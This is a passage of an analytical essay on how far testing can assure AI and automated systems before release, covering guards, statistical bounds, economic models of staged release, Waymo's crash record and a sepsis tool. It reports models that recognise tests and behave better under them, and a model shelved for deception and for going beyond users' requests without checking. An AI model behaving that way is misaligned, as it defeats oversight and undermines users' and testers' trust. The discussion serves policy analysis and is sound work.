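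Engineers can also add a guard, a simple component that checks what a complicated one does and steps in when it leaves safe limits. A nuclear reactor's protection system can watch a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and shut the reactor down if one goes out of range, without modeling everything in the core. The triage tool could have a guard that marks any patient with very low oxygen as urgent, whatever the model suggests. That guard would take only a few lines of ordinary software, and an engineer could check every one.

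A guard is most useful where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof step by step, however the model found it. The triage guard is much weaker because it can't help a patient who has normal measurements but is about to collapse. People can also disable a guard that gets in the way, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency braking.

### Why learned components weaken the argument

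A programmer can usually explain why a conventional program does what it does, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training. Its developers hope it will do as well on similar examples as it did in training, but they have no specification of how it works to check it against. Without one, Bloomfield and Rushby think developers may not be entitled to the prior confidence that lets a small amount of testing provide a lot of assurance for aircraft. Developers can only test the network from outside, by trying random inputs or asking people to provoke bad behaviour, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this gives "very low confidence".

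"Very low" here means low by the standards of aviation. Testing from outside is enough to show that a model that sorts holiday photos makes few mistakes, because a mistake there does little harm. It becomes inadequate as the tolerable failure rate falls, and that rate falls as use grows. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

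*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes trusting the learned component as little as possible and putting guards around it. The paper calls this the safe use of AI, as opposed to safe AI. It describes a range of systems, from those where AI only interprets what the sensors detect and conventional software does the rest, to those where a general-purpose language model does almost everything and the rest of the system is little more than a wrapper. The more of the system's work AI does, the less conventional engineering there is to support an argument that the system is safe.

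Even at the easier end, the approach has a serious gap. A guard that stops a robotaxi from hitting pedestrians has to know where they are, and recognising them takes AI. Engineers can use a second, different model, but it may share the first one's blind spots. They can also use a sensor that measures distance without identifying objects, but then the car may brake for a plastic bag. Restricting the car to a few mapped streets, low speeds and good weather helps, because it then has fewer things to recognise and more time to stop.

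Bloomfield and Rushby say that aligning an opaque model is intractable. Their argument does not fully support so strong a claim, and research into how models work could prove them wrong. But a developer that has to submit a safety case today cannot rely on future research.

### General-purpose models

Someone testing the triage tool can define a representative patient, but nobody can define a representative use of a general-purpose model. People use such a model to write wedding speeches, debug software and ask about chest pain, and next year they will use it for things nobody is doing now. A million trials without a failure last spring are evidence about last spring's uses, but not necessarily about later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby, like Dobbe, think hazards can be analysed only in a particular setting, but they want developers to help by studying a representative set of uses in detail.

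Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem for the rule of three, because attackers search for inputs that fail instead of choosing them at random. A model might refuse 999,999 of a million dangerous requests, but an attacker needs only the wording that works. Outsiders spent 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and found none. Even if each hour had been an independent trial, that result could not rule out a rate of about one success per 330 hours, and 42 people could put in that many hours in one working day. Amazon's researchers later found a narrower bypass, which is consistent with the earlier result. That result covered only universal jailbreaks and a certain amount of effort, though people could easily mistake it for a broader claim.

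The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report noted that some models can recognise tests. This makes the rule of three unreliable, and more testing does not fix the problem. Suppose a model does something harmful on one real task in 1,000, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. In 10,000 tests, the expected number of failures is 0.1, so there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The testers would then put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000, when it is really 10 in 10,000. With a million tests, they would probably see about ten failures and conclude with more confidence that the rate was 1 in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 100.

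In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on for them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Testers of AI models can similarly build tests from records of real tasks, or observe how a model behaves when staff use it for their own work. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, and investigators could find it in the code. An AI model may learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet detect this from the model's weights with confidence.

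### What tests do catch

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and that it would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

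The second problem seems to have come with persistence, which customers want. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it may also try to get around limits on what it is permitted to do.

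The tests worked here because the behaviour was common enough to show up. By the rule of three, if a model deceives its user on one task in 100, there is a 95% chance that 300 tests will reveal it at least once. Testers also knew what to look for, because developers have worried about deception for years and have built tests for it.

The decision is good evidence that testing before release can stop a leading company's model, even one with a launch date. It is harder to say how reliable the process is, because OpenAI set the bar, ran the tests and judged the result, and the news reports do not give the rate at which the model deceived people or the rate that would have been acceptable. One failed model also does not show how many faulty ones pass. A deceptive model that recognised the tests and behaved honestly during them would have produced the same results as an honest model, so such tests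 are best at catching models that are bad at hiding what they do.

Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar asymmetry. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed, but to show that it lacks one, they have to rule out that someone with better tools, more time or a cleverer prompt would succeed where they failed. A positive result is therefore much more reliable than a negative one, yet a developer who wants permission to release a model usually needs a negative one.

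### Claims that evidence can support before release

Whether assurance first is possible depends on the claim that a regulator wants assured.

| Claim | Evidence available before release | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In one department, nurses with the triage tool underrate no more critically ill patients than nurses without it | A supervised trial with about 2,000 such patients | Whether nurses stay alert after a year |
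| On approved streets in good weather, a robotaxi injures no more people per mile than human drivers | Several million miles of supervised driving | Deaths, other conditions and later software |
| The robotaxi kills no more people per mile than human drivers | Design arguments, guards and simulation | The actual rate, until the fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles |
| A general-purpose model lacks a particular dangerous ability | Serious attempts by experts to bring it out | Better techniques, new tools, and a model that hides the ability |

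The first two claims can be shown before deployment, because they concern a definite use in a limited setting and harms that happen often enough to count. A company can give good reasons for the third before launch but cannot measure it, so a regulator that accepts those reasons should also require the company to keep counting harms after launch. The fourth is the strongest claim testing can support for a general-purpose model, and it covers only dangers that somebody has named. No available evidence would justify the claim that such a model is safe in general.

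A developer or customer can move a model up the table by restricting what it does. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model only to sort referral letters among five departments. If the model sorts 3,000 past letters without a mistake, the bound on its error rate is 1 in 1,000. At 100 letters a day, the hospital can expect no more than about one misdirected letter every ten days, which staff can fix by passing it to the right department. A public chatbot that passed the same number of tests but was used a billion times a day could still fail up to a million times a day.

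## When early release is worth its risk in economic models

Some evidence about a system's safety appears only once many people are using it. A regulator can allow its release now and risk harm, or delay it and lose the benefits in the meantime. Economists who model this choice for AI reach different conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about how society discovers harm and whether it can undo a release.

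### A choice over two periods

Suppose a new AI system would give each person a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods. There is a 0.2 chance that the system is harmful, in which case it does harm worth 4 per person in every period of use. The expected harm is 0.8 per period, so each person gains 0.2 per period on average. Nobody can tell beforehand whether the system is harmful, but one period of use by everyone would reveal it.

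If the regulator releases the system to everyone and can withdraw it later, the first period is worth 0.2 per person. In the second period, the regulator withdraws the system if it is harmful. That leaves a 0.8 chance that everyone gets a benefit of 1, which is worth 0.8 per person and brings the total to 1.0.

The regulator could instead begin with a test on 1% of people. If the test would also reveal any harm, the second period is again worth 0.8, but the first is worth only 0.002 because almost everyone goes without the system. The total is about 0.80, so releasing to everyone at once is better.

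The answer changes if nobody can undo a release. Everyone who receives the system in the first period keeps it in the second, even if it is harmful, so releasing it to everyone is worth 0.2 in each period, or 0.40 in total. The test is still worth 0.80, because only 1% of people are stuck with the system if it is harmful.

A greater harm can also make early release not worth its risk, even when the regulator can withdraw the system. If the harm is 10, people lose 1 on average in the first period, which is more than the 0.8 they can expect to gain in the second.

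| Case | Release to all at once | 1% test that reveals harm | 1% test that reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 4, reversible | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Harm of 4, irreversible | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Harm of 10, reversible | −0.20 | 0.79 | −0.01 |

The last column matters because a test may be too small to reveal anything, which leaves the regulator as ignorant as before, with one period gone. If the harm is 4, the regulator would then release the system to everyone for the second period, for a total of 0.20. It would have done better to release the system to everyone at once, even if that release were irreversible. If the harm is 10, the regulator would keep the system off the market and would have lost 0.01 on the test.

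Real cases usually lie between these extremes. With a harm of 4 and an irreversible release, the small test is better if it has more than about a one in three chance of exposing a harmful system. If the test is sure to expose the harm but the regulator might not be able to undo a full release, the test is better when the chance that the release can't be undone exceeds about one in three.

### When time brings the evidence

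Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If that happens, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

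Society learns in this model simply because time passes. As long as no disaster happens, the probability *p* that one is coming falls at the rate

*dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)*

where λ measures how quickly a disaster would arrive if one were coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, *p* starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. By this equation, *p* is down to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

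In slightly simplified form, a sector should switch when

*Z − Y > pλη [Y/(ρ − g) + (D − 1)Z/(ρ − G)]*

Here *Y* and *Z* are the sector's output with the old and new technology, *g* and *G* are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The chance that the sector can't switch back is η, and *D* is the harm after a disaster as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes now and the sector can't switch back, multiplied by everything society would lose from then on.

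The sectors that could do the least harm should switch first, and the others should follow, slowly at first and then faster as *p* falls. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm ranges from one to five times output and that half the sectors can't switch back. The new technology should then take about 40 years to reach every sector if it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

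In this model, faster growth in a technology's capabilities slows its adoption. Faster growth makes a disaster worse because the harm increases with those capabilities. It also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, and a short delay sacrifices little of that value. This result holds only in sectors where the harm would exceed output. In sectors where the harm would be smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

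The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve less weight than the principle, because the illustration assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which leaves little to gain from hurrying. If it started out 50% more productive, about 12% of sectors would switch immediately under the same rule in the slower-growing case, and all of them would switch within about 29 years.

A more serious problem is that, in the economic model, society learns just as fast when nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without wide adoption. That is reasonable for an AI system's ability to write cyberattack code, which testers can study in a laboratory, but not for the habits nurses form around a triage tool. The economic model also counts years without a disaster under a weak version of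 the technology as evidence about much stronger versions. A new AI system may have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked, so a year without a disaster should be less reassuring than the equation implies.

Companies that ignore some of the harm to outsiders, as in Choi's model, adopt the technology too early. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, because a sector that could greatly harm society may have little to lose itself. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media companies that profit from AI-generated disinformation. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but a uniform tax could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider letting low-harm sectors adopt freely while the others wait until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is a ban with exemptions rather than a supervised trial.

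### When only use brings the evidence

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that society discovers harm only by using the system. If a share *x* of people use a harmful system in the first period, the chance that the regulator finds out is also *x*. If no harm comes to light, the probability that the system is harmful falls from *p* to

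*p′ = p(1 − x)/[p(1 − x) + (1 − p)]*

In the two-period example, a clean first period with half the population would lower the probability from 20% to about 11%. A clean test on 1% of the population would lower it only to 19.8%, and testing first would be worth about 0.21, barely more than if the test revealed nothing.

When the release is reversible, giving the system to everyone is worth

*b − pd + δ(1 − p)b*

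where *b* is the benefit per period, *d* is the harm and δ is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the average result of the first period, and the last is the value of continuing only if the system proves safe. With the numbers in the example, the total is positive for any harm below 9. At a harm of 6, people lose 0.2 on average in the first period, but what the regulator learns makes the second worth 0.8. Even a regulator who expects the system to do more harm than good may therefore want to release it to everyone, as long as a smaller release would teach too little.

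Irreversibility makes it attractive to release a system to only some people at first. With a harm of 4, Gans's assumptions give a value of *0.2 + 0.8x − 0.6x²*, where *x* is the share of people who get the system first. The value is highest when that share is two-thirds, at 0.47, compared with 0.40 for releasing the system to everyone. An optimistic regulator holds back some of the release, while a pessimistic one may allow a partial release that it would otherwise have refused.

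Gans also uses the same two-period model for Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning, which Gans calls "lab learning". In this model, lab learning justifies delay only if adoption is irreversible. If the regulator can withdraw the system, it may as well release it as soon as the average benefit is positive, because the laboratory will produce its evidence whether or not the system is released. The case for waiting therefore depends on both how society learns and whether adoption is irreversible.

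Learning also becomes less valuable as society gets better at limiting harm. In the reversible example, discovering a harmful system after one period adds 0.6 to the total when the harm is 4, but only 0.2 when it is 2. A country that invested in the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have less reason to release systems early to learn about them.

Gans's assumption about small tests is very pessimistic for harms that affect users individually. If a product is meant for 100 million people, a 1% test has a million users, and a side effect that hits one user in 100,000 would probably show up about ten times. But the assumption is much more reasonable for harms that come from mass use. Gans's example is a social media algorithm that seems innocuous at first but changes behaviour more broadly once in general use. Similarly, a test on 1% of voters would provide little evidence about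 what happens to an election when everyone gets their news from the same chatbot.

### When developers are too optimistic

In both of these models, everyone agrees on the probability of harm. Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that the regulator can't observe what a developer believes. They also let the regulator choose the size of the test.

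Their rule begins with a comparison. The regulator should release a system to everyone at once if

*u ≥ (N + χ)h*

where *u* is the benefit to each user, minus the harm the user can expect to suffer from using it, and *h* is the expected harm that each additional user does to every person in a population of *N*. The term χ is 1 if the developer suffers from that harm too and 0 if it doesn't. An unregulated developer would leave out *N* and use its own, lower estimate of *h*.

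If the system fails this comparison, the regulator should order a test on a limited number of people. The regulator then repeats the comparison with the new evidence and either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. Developers may run such tests voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but in the economic model they test on too many people.

In the model, a test on *m* people produces information with probability *(m/κ)^α*, where κ is the number needed for certainty and α is between 0 and 1. The lower α is, the more likely a small test is to be informative. In the example with a harm of 10, suppose κ is the whole population and α is a half. A test on 1% of people then has a 10% chance of settling whether the system is harmful, and a test on 16% has a 40% chance. Each person tested loses 1 on average, while settling the question is worth 0.8 per person in the whole population.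 The best test covers 16% of people and is worth a net 0.16 per person in the whole population.

The regulator could instead let the developer choose, but make it pay for all the harm that occurs. If the developer also receives the full benefit and agrees that the chance of harm is 0.2, it will choose the 16% test by itself. But if it thinks the chance is 0.15, it expects to lose only 0.5 per person tested and is more confident that the system will pass, so it tests on 72% of people. By the regulator's estimate, society then loses 0.04 per person instead of gaining 0.16. A developer that puts the chance at 0.1 or less would skip the test and release the system to everyone.

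The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, charging more optimistic developers more to offset their optimism. But then every developer would pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate would get the size of the test right only on average. A cap of 16% avoids the problem, because any developer more optimistic than the regulator will want to test on at least that many people.

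The argument against taxes does not apply to all of them. After the test, a tax works well in the model, since the regulator can charge nothing for a good system and take all the revenue from a bad one. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax that jumps sharply when a developer departs from the right test size would work as well as the cap. Their result favours a firm limit on test size, whether a cap or a tax enforces it.

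Gans concludes instead in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) that liability often does better than restrictions set in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues also expect liability to work well where developers know much more than the regulator, the two mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay.

The calculation for the 16% test also assumes everyone knows whether the test has settled the question. A test of an AI system may come back clean because the system is safe or because the test missed the harm. If the test catches a harmful system only 40% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of harm from 20% to just 13%. The expected harm is then still 1.3, more than the benefit of 1, so the regulator would refuse the system whatever the result and should not run the test.

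Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so the regulator allows or forbids the system without testing it first. This suits published model weights, because a release to 1% of people can't stay that small. It works poorly for other irreversible systems. For example, even if one hospital can't get rid of a triage tool, other hospitals can still learn from its experience. In the two-period example with a harm of 4, applying the special case would lead the regulator to release the system to everyone, yielding 0.40, when an informative test would yield 0.80.

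### A limit that moves with the evidence

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a company that learns things during development that the regulator can't see. The regulator doesn't even know how much there is to learn, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, however the company's knowledge develops. In their 2024 version, the company pays a fixed fee to take part and may then develop or deploy the technology up to a hard limit at no further charge.

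In a revision of November 2025, Koh and Sanguanmoo drop the fee and let the limit move as the regulator's own evidence changes. They call this an adaptive sandbox. If *l* is how far the company has taken the technology and *L* is the current limit, the charge φ is

*φ(l) = 0 if l ≤ L, and infinite if l > L*

Suppose that taking the technology one step further brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, causes harm of 4, of which the company bears only half. Society loses on average if the chance of harm is above 25%, but the company wants to continue until the chance reaches 50%. If the company stops before the limit, a regulator with the same information would want to stop too. With a tax on each step, however, the company might stop to save money even when the regulator would want to continue.

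A company that wants to continue gives the regulator much less information, because it may think the chance of harm is 5% or 40%. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the second case "weak optimism". A few quiet months might lower the company's estimate from 60%, at which it would have stopped, to 40%, at which it would go ahead even though society could expect to lose 0.6 on the next step. Without a firm limit, a little learning can therefore be worse than none. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this result against AI executives, including Sam Altman, who present learning from gradual release as a reason for confidence.

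The hard limit stops even a company that has correctly learned that its technology is safe, and the company then has to wait until the regulator has seen enough evidence to raise the limit. The policy therefore works better with an expert regulator, who can raise the limit sooner when the technology is safe and lower it sooner when it isn't. The company can't win a higher limit by stopping early as a bargaining tactic, because the regulator would take this as a sign that the technology had already gone far enough.

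Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that expansion is irreversible, so their regulator can halt it but not withdraw the technology. They concede that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but they do it here because some harms from new technology are rare and extreme, so a company may grow steadily more confident until disaster happens. This is a good reason to limit a frontier model with dangerous abilities, but a weak reason to limit a tool that sorts referral letters, where mistakes are frequent, small and easy to see.

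### What the models leave out

All of these models need a probability of harm, and their answers can be very sensitive to it. In the reversible example with a harm of 4, release to all beats an informative test by 1.0 to 0.80 when the probability is 0.2, but the test is better by 0.70 to 0.50 when the probability is 0.3. Expert estimates differ by much more than this. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey on extreme risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates differed by a factor of about 100.

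Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so their regulator is right by assumption whenever it disagrees with a developer. If a real regulator is too pessimistic, the same rule will keep good products off the market. The model therefore gives no grounds for rejecting Lyons's objection that officials know less than developers.

The models add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the government can redistribute the gains freely, but it cannot compensate people who die. Koopman and Widen's limits on the risk to particular groups would have to be added to any rule based on totals.

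These models also leave out competition. Guerreiro and colleagues model a single developer, and none of the models includes the risk that a company abroad will release a similar system during the test. If that happens, waiting gives up the benefit without preventing the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues point to newer work on international competition and consider cooperation between countries essential when harm crosses borders.

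The models also do not show that real sandboxes work. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviews a decade of financial sandboxes and finds evidence that they help participating companies, but none on whether the resulting innovation benefits anyone else. Financial sandboxes typically combine guidance with looser rules, whereas the regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model can refuse a release. The European Union's AI sandboxes are meant to promote both innovation and safety, but *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls it an open and contested question whether they can.

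## What haste and delay have cost on roads and in hospitals

Economic models of early release mostly use invented numbers. The best real numbers come from roads and hospitals, where the harm from haste is much easier to see than the harm from delay. When a driverless car hits somebody, there is a victim and usually a report. But researchers can only estimate how many people would have been spared if a safe car had arrived five years earlier, because nobody can identify them.

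### RAND's estimate for driverless cars

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated the effects of introducing driverless cars sooner or later on American roads. They compared a policy that lets consumers use the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios RAND examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of the country's driving by 2060. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, which takes until 2040. Buyers then switch faster, so the cars reach 80% of driving in 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, about 520,000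 fewer than in the first scenario.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes passages showing that the permissive policy saved more lives over 30 years under every combination of conditions the researchers tried, and over 15 years under nearly all of them.

These figures depend on assumptions about how fast the cars will improve and how fast people will adopt them, so they are not forecasts. In their documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves explain that the model does not predict either rate. The user supplies both, and the model calculates how many people die. The most important assumption is that cars need wide use to become much safer. Waiting could match early release if cars improved quickly without wide deployment, but *The Enemy of Good* calls that implausible.

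A rough calculation shows that the number of lives saved depends heavily on the length of the wait. If adoption and improvement both proceed at a constant rate and human driving stays the same, the first scenario saves about 1.9 times as many lives as the second, which is close to RAND's own ratio. Under the same assumptions, the strict policy would save as many lives by 2070 as the permissive one if the wait lasted just under six years, because buyers take up the better cars faster. A five-year wait may therefore cause no net loss of life in the long run, but a twenty-year wait would cause a very large one.

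The permissive policy also has a practical problem, which is that nobody could tell when a car had become 10% safer. To have even odds of confirming that from deaths alone, a company would have to drive about 22 billion miles. A regulator who believed a car was 10% safer might easily be admitting one that was 10% more dangerous. Kalra acknowledged the difficulty. She also thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry. Something like this happened to Cruise, whose owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis 14 months after the San Francisco collision. (Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. According to RAND, he had no influence on the research.)

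Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object to talk of lives saved by driverless cars because they think it draws attention away from other ways to make roads safer. The RAND model allows for improvements in human-driven cars, but it compares release dates for one technology, so it cannot show whether lower speed limits or better crossings would save more people sooner.

### Waymo's crash record

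Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how human drivers would have done over the same distance, using police crash records and mileage data from the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault.

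| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The ranges depend on the number of Waymo crashes in each row. The first is wide because it is based on three crashes, but even its lower end would be a large improvement. None of the ranges accounts for mistakes in the comparison itself, and critics have focused on those.

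Human drivers do not report every crash, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The company makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers. But it classifies a crash as serious only if it obtains a police report, and three missing cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

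In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety equipment with an average that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and twenty-year-old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the robotaxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Nobody has good mileage data for sober drivers alone, so robotaxis can't yet be compared with them. But a resident who wants to know whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer needs the average, because drunk drivers use those streets too.

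The record doesn't cover some conditions. The five areas get little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo also concedes that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. It is close to the 275 million miles that would have been enough if no one had died in crashes involving its cars, but people have. In one fatal crash in January 2025, a speeding driver ran into stopped traffic that included an empty robotaxi.

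Outsiders can check much of this because the company publishes its mileage and identifies each crash it counts, but they depend on its willingness to disclose this information. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, note that the federal government's published crash reports do not include miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

Only an enormous bias could explain reductions of this size if the cars were no safer. On city streets in good weather, these cars almost certainly injure far fewer people than human drivers do, and pedestrians have benefited about as much as anyone. Koopman and Widen's fear that automation might shift risk onto pedestrians has not come true here.

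### Faults that crash rates miss

Waymo has had a series of recalls despite its low crash rates. One began with a software release in August 2025. The cars were already programmed to keep out of the way of buses, and the release changed how they predicted other vehicles' behaviour. When a car had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on past. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo lists 12 police citations and no collisions, and says all 3,067 cars had corrected software by 17 November.

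The correction may not have worked. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars, and most of the incidents it was examining had happened after the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Nobody could tell from tens of millions of good miles how the August release would behave beside a school bus.

Another recall shows how quickly a company can correct a fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi drove onto a flooded road. The same day, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could go if faster roads were at risk of flooding, according to its filing with NHTSA. Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) that the recall covered 3,791 cars.

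Waymo's cars have done worse on freeways. The company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones. In June it reported more than a dozen such incidents, and it resumed freeway service later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in other states.

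Waymo issued two more recalls that month, covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other, which followed a collision, concerned hand signals from police. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had finished the repair for hand signals but was still working on the one for closed lanes. Federal investigators are also looking into a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

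Waymo points out that nobody was hurt when its cars entered closed freeway lanes. That is somewhat reassuring, but a dozen or so incursions without an injury are too few to rule out an injury rate of one in five, and the people in a closed lane are mostly road workers on foot. The crash comparison can't settle the matter because it excludes freeways, and a company with an excellent safety record on the roads it has measured may still not be ready for a new kind of road.

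### Whether the record favours early release

Waymo cites the RAND research to explain why nobody should wait for perfect cars, but it has followed a much stricter policy than the one RAND found best. It checks each software release against a safety case before using it, and it opens service in new cities in stages.

Waymo's results cast doubt on RAND's main assumption, that driverless cars need wide deployment to improve quickly. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had reduced serious injuries by more than 90% compared with human drivers, although their total driverless mileage was less than a hundredth of 1% of what Americans drive in a year. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had already found a reduction of roughly the same size in injury crashes over the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The comparison is loose because RAND measured deaths on all kinds of road, but rapid improvement without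 wide deployment now looks quite plausible, at least on city streets.

Waiting for a safer car also means that each mile driven prevents more crashes. Waymo's fleet had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A fleet only 10% safer than human drivers would have needed to drive nearly ten times as far to prevent as many. If its cars had shared the fault that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, ten times as many would have done so.

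Caution has also done harm. If Waymo could have run ten times as many of its present cars just as safely, there would have been about 500 fewer serious crashes. It is hard to say how much caution limited the fleet, since Waymo also had to buy the cars and map the cities. Waymo is also the most successful company, and a rule that allowed every car its maker believed to be slightly better than a human driver would have applied equally to Uber and Cruise.

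I would therefore

 read Waymo's record as good evidence for gradual release, with real driverless miles at every stage, and as weak evidence for admitting cars at the 10% mark.

### A sepsis tool that spread before outsiders tested it

An outside test by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis tool. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* compared the tool's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital over about ten months. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

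One measure of accuracy is how often a tool gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and the Michigan researchers found 63%. At the alert level they chose, the tool flagged 6,971 stays and was wrong about 88% of them. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It could have helped the 183 patients it flagged whose sepsis clinicians had not treated promptly, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

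Epic replied that the researchers had not first tuned the tool to their hospital, as customers should. That may explain some of the gap, but a hospital that had read only Epic's figures would have had little reason to expect the gap.

The study shows that the tool predicted badly in one hospital system, but not how many patients the tool harmed, because the researchers compared its scores with records and had no group of patients treated without it. Harm is plausible, since nurses who learn that seven in eight alerts are false may ignore the true ones too. But nobody has counted the patients who were harmed or died as a result, if there were any, even though this is the best-known case of haste in medical AI.

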